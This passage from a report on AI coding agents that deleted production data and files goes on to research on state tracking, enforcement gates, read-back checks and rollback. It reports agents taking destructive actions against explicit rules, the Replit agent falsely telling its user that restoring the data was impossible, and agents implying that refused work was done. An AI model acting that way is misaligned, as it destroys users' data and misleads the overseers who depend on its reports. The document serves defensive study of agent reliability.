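The instruction to protect the original could not prevent this, because the agent was deleting only the mirror, according to its account of the folders. The agent could have searched the mirror for junctions before running the script. A trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have shown more than seven times as many files as the mirror itself contained.

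The script finished in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to read along and stop it. It also damaged the project's version history, which was in the same folder tree. According to InternetUA, the version-control program Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

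### Cases that need another label

There is not yet enough evidence to group the television edit lost in October 2026 with these four cases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a report by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The newspaper's sources said that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Even if the sources are right, nothing in the report indicates what the agent was trying to do or what it thought the files were.

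Another loss seems to come from a programming mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes it to a "variable collision", which suggests that the command contained a path the agent didn't intend. An agent can make that mistake even when it knows where everything is. The incident in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* is closer to the four cases above, since the agent reportedly mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

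*Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes both a coding error and an outdated test result. Antigravity, a coding agent, ran a command to edit about 54 source files. The command opened each file for writing, which empties it, before reading the text it was supposed to edit. The agent had also reported that the project compiled successfully. This was true when the test ran, but the test came before the edit, so it was not evidence of the files' state afterward.

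### Why the reports cannot separate perception from planning

The table gives several possible explanations for each of the four main cases, in the terms used so far. The reports don't establish which explanation is right.

| Case | The agent never observed the fact | The fact was in its history, but it did not use it to work out the state | It had the state right and still chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
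| Gemini CLI | The failed command printed nothing | The command printed an error | Unlikely |
| Opus 5 | It never looked up which database the address belonged to | It had seen the address labeled as the live database | It knew the database was live but not what the command would do |
| PocketOS | It never looked up what used the volume | Earlier output had linked the volume to production | It disregarded the rule against deleting |
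| 48,218 files | It never checked for junctions | It had seen the junctions in a folder listing | It knew about them but wrote a script that followed them |

Allchin could tell such explanations apart with a probe, a capacity test and an exact calculation of the best play. None of these exists for a commercial model working on somebody's laptop, where the owner sees only the commands and what the agent wrote.

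An agent's account of its mistake is weak evidence of the state of the system. Gemini CLI told Gupta that the files had gone to "an unknown location", although by Gupta's analysis most of them no longer existed. In another case from July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database despite a freeze on changes, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the old version was impossible. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* reports that Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

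The PocketOS agent's explanation fits the known facts, so it looks more reliable, but a model given the commands, the outcome and an angry question can write a plausible confession whatever led to the deletion. "I guessed instead of verifying" would fit nearly every case in the table. Statements written before the action are somewhat better evidence, although Okcu and colleagues found that a model may settle on a move well before it states one in its reasoning.

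A better test would restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, with one sentence added, such as "this volume contains the production data". If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, the likely cause would be that it had lacked that fact or failed to use it. If it deleted the volume as often as before, the fault would be in how it chooses actions. The test requires the agent's complete context and a copy of the system that can be safely damaged, and the owner of a deleted database rarely has these.

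Incident databases add errors of their own. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In Crane's account, the agent understood the task, ran into a problem and chose a destructive way around it. Sorting incidents by their summaries would put this one under the wrong cause. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) merges Gupta's loss of files with an unrelated security flaw in the same product. One of the AI Incident Database's three reports on the Opus 5 case dates it to early August, although Antipov had described it on 30 July.

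The reports also don't show how often agents do this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. The count is useful as a list of cases to look into, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. If the 188 cases came from a million runs, the rate would be one in about 5,300, and if they came from a billion, one in about 5.3 million. The count may also be too low, because a wrong refund is easier to miss than a deleted database, or too high, because a vivid story can be included more than once.

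For the same reason, the reports can't show how much skipping a check adds to the risk. Creating a folder nearly always works, so an agent that never lists the folder afterward rarely has a problem as a result. Gupta's case shows that the check would have helped that day. Measuring how much it helps in general would require comparing many runs with and without it, including those where nothing went wrong.

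### What makes a lost state expensive

Whether an agent can undo an action depends on the system as much as on the command. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be reversed for 48 hours, but the same deletion made through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface too, so the same mistake would now do much less damage. In the Antigravity case, the user pressed "Undo", but the files stayed empty. Requiring approval before each command gives a person the chance to notice a false assumption, but Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let Claude Code ask for approval less often to save time.

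Mistakes also do more harm when other people use the system. The developer of the comparison website could rebuild it at leisure, but PocketOS's customers had people arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars and no record of who they were. The restored database was three months out of date, and the payment company Stripe had continued to bill newer customers who were missing from it. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks. An agent working on that database the next day would have been wrong about which customers PocketOS had, even if it read every record correctly.

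Late discovery makes this worse, because a rollback also removes whatever people have entered since the error. If a booking system takes 50 new bookings an hour, going back to the moment before a mistake erases about 8 bookings if the mistake is found after ten minutes, and 1,200 if it is found after a day. A single wrong entry is harder to notice than a full deletion. If an agent marks the wrong booking as paid, the database still looks normal, and other programs will go on using the false entry.

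Agents may also prolong the damage. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that the agents in the Gemini and Replit cases could not repair what they had broken, and Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake. In the two newer cases, however, Opus 5 interrupted its work to check for damage and told the developer what it had done, and Claude Code opened its report on the 48,218 files with a plea to stop and read. Both warnings came after the data was gone, but they let the owners start recovery within minutes. How much they could recover depended on copies made earlier, and a backup that has stopped working can go unnoticed until someone needs it. The program director of *The Challenge* blamed a failed backup system for the loss of the edit, and the team had to re-edit the season from the raw footage.

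## Is it better to show an agent the state, tell it what follows, or block wrong actions?

A developer can keep the state in a separate program instead of relying on the agent to track it. The program can show the agent the state, tell it what the state implies for the next action, or block commands that conflict with the state. In the lock-toggling test, agents with an accurate table of locks still tried to move locked files, so showing the state may not be enough. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared the three options using the same models and tasks.

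### A program that tracks the steps of a project

In each test, a user gives the agent a project with 5 to 18 steps, such as buying equipment, and then asks for the steps out of order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes what some others depend on. A program outside the agent's prompt, the task-state machine, keeps track of the project as

G = (V, E, σ, α).

V is the set of steps, E records which steps require which others, σ gives the status of each step, and α contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again. A step has one of four statuses:

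- CANCELLED: the user has called it off.
- DONE: a receipt proves that the agent has carried it out.
- BLOCKED: it requires another step that is not finished.
- TODO: none of these applies, so the agent should do it when asked.

To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt, which is a line containing the step's code and the current request's work-order number. Each request has a new number, so repeating an old receipt doesn't count as new work. Saying in ordinary prose that the work is finished has no effect. The program uses the agent's own model to extract the steps and their prerequisites from the user's instructions. A component called the matcher uses the same model to work out which step each request refers to.

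The state reaches the agent in one of four ways:

- Transcript: the agent has only the instructions and the conversation.
- Checklist: an accurate list of all steps and their statuses accompanies every user message.
- Directive: the program adds one line about the requested step, for example that it is already done and the agent should not redo it.
- Enforcement gate: the agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses work that conflicts with the state.

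The conversations have 44 turns and include traps, such as requests for blocked steps and new mentions of finished steps. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistakes.

### A finished step comes up again

In one conversation, Qwen3-235B obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15. At turn 20, the user brought up the insurance again in different words and with a new work-order number. The agent's instructions were to perform each step once unless the user ordered a redo, so it should have confirmed that the work was done.

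With only the transcript, the agent repeated the step. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still repeated it. With the directive, it replied that the work was complete and did nothing. It also took no further action with the gate, so there was no action to block.

Zhang, Kweon and Han replayed 248 such moments to find out why the agent repeats itself. With the transcript alone, 21% of the sampled replies repeated the finished step. In most repeats, the model checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was done. Adding the checklist lowered the rate to 10%, and the directive lowered it to 1%. Deleting the agent's earlier receipt from the conversation raised the rate to 79%. The model seems to rely on its own receipts more than on a list someone else provides.

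### Results with and without reasoning

The table gives the share of successful conversations for ten-step projects, with 128 conversations per figure. In the "own ledger" condition, the agent writes its own status list, which nobody checks. Qwen3-235B sometimes writes a work line inside an explicit refusal. The strict score counts that line as work, while the lenient score ignores it.

| Condition | No reasoning, strict | No reasoning, lenient | Reasoning, strict |
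|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Own ledger | 0.70 | 0.81 | – |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Enforcement gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Without reasoning, each stronger form of control improved the strict score. Small differences per turn add up over the 16 scored turns in each conversation. The agent handled 91.0% of scored turns correctly with the transcript and 99.9% with the gate.

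The results depend on the scoring. Under the lenient score, the checklist is clearly better than the transcript, but the differences between the checklist and the directive, and between the directive and the gate, are no longer statistically significant. A version with real tool calls avoids this problem, because a call either happens or doesn't. In that version, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% of conversations with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with the directive and 98% with the gate. This is better evidence that telling the agent what follows from the state works better than showing it the state. It also suggests that blocking adds little when the model usually follows the directive.

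Under strict scoring, the agent did better with its own ledger than with the accurate checklist. Zhang, Kweon and Han take this as a sign that writing down a status affects behavior more than reading one. The lenient scores, 0.81 and 0.79, are so close that they hardly support this. Even with its own ledger, the agent sometimes repeated finished steps, and in 24 of 26 cases the ledger already listed the step as DONE.

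With reasoning, no neighboring pair among the four main conditions differs significantly on ten-step projects. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, the checklist still raised the score from 0.63 to 0.88, while the directive reached 0.95 and the gate 0.93.

Reasoning helped the transcript agent only when the instructions stated that each step is performed once. The reasoning model with the transcript scored 0.80 when the instructions included that sentence and 0.29 when they didn't, although the traps also came at slightly different points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, went from 16 successes in 32 conversations to 32 when it had both reasoning and the sentence. Stating the rule clearly may therefore be enough for a capable reasoning model in a test like this one.

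The gate's high score is also weak evidence that the agent tracks the state well. An agent with no memory that carries out every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate, because the gate would block nearly all of its mistakes.

### What limits each method

The checklist and the directive work only if the model follows them. On 15-step projects without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, obeyed 85% of the directives not to act, Qwen3-235B obeyed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all of them. Moving the directive from the user's message to the system prompt cut Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects from 0.84 to 0.39.

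A gate that blocks wrong actions can't make the agent perform the right ones. Across ten sets of conversations, Qwen3-235B left out 68 steps it should have taken. In 35 cases the program had wrongly marked the step as blocked, in 17 the agent declined a step it had been told to do, and in 16 the agent wrote the wrong code or number.

Zhang, Kweon and Han inserted random errors into the gate's record to measure how much the gate depends on it. Success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per conversation, to 0.41 with 1.9, and to 0.06 with 6.5. A false DONE was the most harmful error. The agent failed in all 12 conversations where this was the only error, typically because it followed the record and skipped work that still had to be done. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the receipts would have corrected about 98% of the decisions that the errors had changed.

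Misread requests caused similar problems. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher identified the right step about 98% of the time, down from 100%, but success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives. That left directives no better than the checklist (0.61). The transcript and checklist agents showed no significant change. In a typical case, the matcher linked a request for "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong equipment step. The program then reported that the work was done or blocked, and the agent accepted this. An agent with only the transcript interpreted the same request correctly.

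Refusals can also mislead the user. In one set of tests with Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 pieces of work, but 70 of the agent's replies read as if the work had been done, because the agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports without reducing success.

A gate that checks only the state can allow steps the user didn't request. When the user asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out all the missing prerequisites and then the step itself. The gate allowed each call because its prerequisites were met by the time the agent made it. This behavior stopped when the gate also refused any step the user hadn't requested. Success rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but with 50 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

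### A gain on airline tasks and a loss on reminders

On the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, Zhang, Kweon and Han had the model turn the airline's written policy into 16 rules, which a program checked before each change to the database. They ran Qwen3-235B without reasoning 100 times under each condition.

| What the program did | Success | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
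| Nothing | 0.39 | 54% | 26 |
| Showed the relevant facts and rules | 0.52 | 38% | 4 |
| Warned once, then let the agent repeat the command | 0.49 | 44% | 8 |
| Blocked the change | 0.54 | 35% | 0 |

Blocking raised success by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. The differences in success between showing, warning and blocking are too small to rank them. But blocking stopped every rule-breaking change, while agents sometimes overrode the warning. In one run, the simulated customer insisted that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent cancelled the booking "as a goodwill gesture".

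The same gate barely affected Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.755. The rules would have caught something in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B's usual mistakes were wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in commands that the policy allowed.

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment over a simulated week. It has 81 scored intentions, and each becomes due when a cue appears in the text, at a certain time, or when a hidden value changes. The score combines precision P, the share of the agent's actions that were due, with recall R, the share of due actions that it performed:

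F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgment | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the program has to interpret free text to decide whether an action is due. With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognized only 37% of the due actions. The gate that relied on the matcher blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due. A gate that blocked only finished or cancelled intentions did much less harm, but neither gate beat the checklist. All runs used the same simulated week, so the exact ranking may not hold for other weeks. Still, the results support blocking actions only on facts that a program can check, such as whether a payment has gone through, and showing the agent anything that needs interpretation.

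### When the user changes the request

The state of a task includes what the user currently wants. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks in coding, math, database queries and other areas into conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws parts of the request, for example by switching to a different programming language. They also built StateForge, a tracker that lists the requirements still in force. When the user drops a requirement, StateForge deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it, then places the updated list just before the user's latest message.

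| What Qwen3.5-122B received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and the tracker's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the exact final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, in a single message | 0.778 |

The gap between the conversation and the single message is 0.411. The tracker closed 0.100 of it, and a perfect tracker would have closed another 0.082. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the gap, persisted even when the model was given the exact requirements.

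Better tracking alone therefore can't solve the problem. The length of the conversation doesn't explain much of the remaining gap either, because a control with the same number of turns but no changes scored 0.734. More likely, the outdated requests stay in the context and continue to influence the answer. If so, the developer could start a new conversation that contains only the current request. This isn't always possible in the middle of a task, because the history may also contain facts about the environment that the agent still needs.

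The study doesn't show that the tracker's explicit list is better than an ordinary recap, because two kinds of recap with the same number of model calls and tokens were not clearly worse. Two existing programs that summarize or compact the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, about the same as the agent scored with no help.

### Reading back after a write

Trackers and gates need accurate information about what the agent's commands did, but a tool's reply isn't always accurate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways the reply can differ from the effect. A command may succeed after the agent has stopped waiting for a reply, succeed without the change being visible yet, succeed only partly, or fail because someone else changed the data first.

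They propose checking the system before trying again:

1. Send the command with a key that identifies this particular piece of work.
2. If the reply is unclear, wait, then read the system's state with a query that changes nothing.
3. If the intended effect is there, stop.
4. If the effect is missing, send the command again with the same key.
5. If the reading is inconclusive, wait and read again.

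A server that supports idempotency keys performs the work only once, even if it receives the command twice. The check must cover the whole intended effect, which for an invoice means its number and amount as well as its existence.

In a simulation with frequent faults, an agent that retried without checking caused duplicate effects, such as extra welcome messages, in 72% of runs and completed the task in 64%. With the checks, these figures were 20% and 100%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the method, because the prompt told the agent without checks to retry blindly. The test also used only 25 runs per condition, two simple tasks and one small model. In a separate run, agents that checked but never retried did about as well as those that did both, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

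The published procedure accepts a clear reply of success without reading anything back, so it would miss a partial write that the tool reports as complete. Catching that requires a check after every write, which would also have revealed Gemini CLI's missing folder. Agents often skip this check unless they are forced to do it. In *Soteria* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 office-type tasks, mostly by writing a file without reading the folder first or the file afterward. When the rules were enforced, it broke none, though its files could still have been incorrect.

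*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design objects in CAD software. Forcing the agents to verify their work almost eliminated unverified claims that it was finished, but had only a marginal effect on silent failures, in which the agent declares a faulty object complete.

### Checking at the moment of action

A fact can change between when an agent reads it and when the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these moments time of check and time of use. An agent might see that a file is unlocked, spend half a minute reasoning, and then move the file after another program has locked it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in browsers, where a page can change after the agent has chosen what to click.

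Rereading the lock just before the move shortens this interval but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires the system that carries out the command to check the condition and make the change as one operation. For example, the agent could send "move this file if it is still at version 17", and the system would refuse if the version had changed. The agent would then have to reread the file's state before deciding what to do.

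Facts in long-term memory need a different check, because they may have been out of date for weeks. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds which stored records affect a proposed action by removing or changing one record at a time, asking the model to plan again, and seeing whether the action changes. If it does, a read-only query checks the record against the live system, or the developer confirms what they want. The program then corrects the record itself, has the agent make a new plan, and checks that plan before anything runs.

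For example, a coding agent's memory might list a branch as unprotected although the team has since protected it. A gate would block the forbidden change, but the agent would try again later because its record would still be wrong. In 150 coding tasks with a corrupted record, GPT-5.6-sol reached the correct and safe outcome 38.7% of the time on its own and 93.3% with *StateWise*. Peng and colleagues built the benchmark around this kind of error, so the improvement on ordinary work is probably smaller.

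An agent can also have outdated knowledge of what its actions do. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores this knowledge as rules of the form "under condition C, action A leads to result Y". The agent may use a rule only after several independent tests have supported it, and the program narrows or retires the rule if later results contradict it. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 42.5% to 66.4% when the agent had no other memory of past actions. The method learns partly by trial and error, which is safe only where mistakes are harmless.

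### Transactions, undo and recovery

A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. *Cordon* (2026) applies this to a whole agent task. Changes to local files stay reversible, and actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email, wait in a queue. When the agent finishes, the program checks the result. It then either makes the changes permanent and releases the queue, or discards everything.

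An agent on a long task can't always wait until the end to commit its changes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses an older database method called a saga, which divides the work into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. The paper warns against letting the model work out the reversing operations itself, since it may get them wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes another design, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them when needed.

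Some actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that undoing one agent's changes is difficult if other agents have been working with the same data. There is also little research on rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

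After a wrong write, the environment has to be restored along with the conversation. If an agent wrongly moves a file to an archive and only the conversation is rewound, the agent's context will still show the file in its old folder. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore save the agent's context and environment together and restore both from the same moment. The agent keeps information from the failed attempt so it can avoid repeating the mistake. *Belayer* (2026) adds that replaying old commands from an uncertain state is unsafe because some may already have taken effect.

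*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose between rolling back and calling a person. Starting from the suspected error, a small model goes back through the agent's steps, lists every write that succeeded, and checks the documentation to see whether each can be reversed. If the agent only read data, the conversation is reset. If the source of the error, such as a misleading web page, is still there, the agent also needs a warning about it. If the agent made any writes, the current version hands the case to a person, leaving automatic repair for later.

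Many errors need no intervention. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered by themselves from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically in two or three steps. Stopping the agent at every error would interrupt many of these recoveries, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest controls for actions that are hard to undo.

The remedies address different failures, and none of them covers all the cases:

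| Failure | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats finished work or starts blocked work | Directive or gate based on receipts | Wrong records and misread requests |
| A command fails or only partly works | Read-back after the write | Damage already done |
| The state changes after the agent reads it | Conditional command | Systems that don't support conditions |
| A stored fact is out of date | Check against the live system, then correct the record | Facts that no query can confirm |
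| The agent misjudges what a command will do | Trial on a copy, or a transaction | Effects that the copy doesn't reproduce |
| A wrong write has taken effect | Restored copy or reversing operation | Emails, payments and other people's later changes |

### What to test before granting write access

Before turning on the gate, a deployer can run the agent on a copy of the system and log the actions the gate would have blocked. If there are few, as with Qwen3.6-35B on the airline tasks, the gate will probably not improve success much. The deployer should also run known correct sequences of actions through the gate to check that it allows them. The airline gate blocked none of 49 such actions, but a gate that the same model produced from the same policy, using an earlier rule format, blocked 10 of them.

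Further tests should create the failures on purpose:

- Reword the requests, and include some that could refer to two different steps. The agent should ask which one the user means. Qwen3-235B went ahead with one of them in 32 of 111 such cases, even with the gate.
- Let a command succeed but report a timeout, and let another fail but report success. The agent should look at the system before it continues.
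- Change a value after the agent has read it. A command that depends on the old value should fail.
- Put an outdated fact into the agent's memory, and see whether the agent checks it before acting on it.
- Refuse a command, and read what the agent tells the user.
- Reverse each type of write and restore a full backup. If a write can't be reversed, the agent should need a person's approval for it or have no access to it.

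The deployer should repeat each test many times, because a few clean runs prove little. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is almost 10% after 30 clean runs and about 1% after 300. An agent that changes 1,000 bookings a day could therefore pass 300 tests and still get about ten bookings wrong each day.
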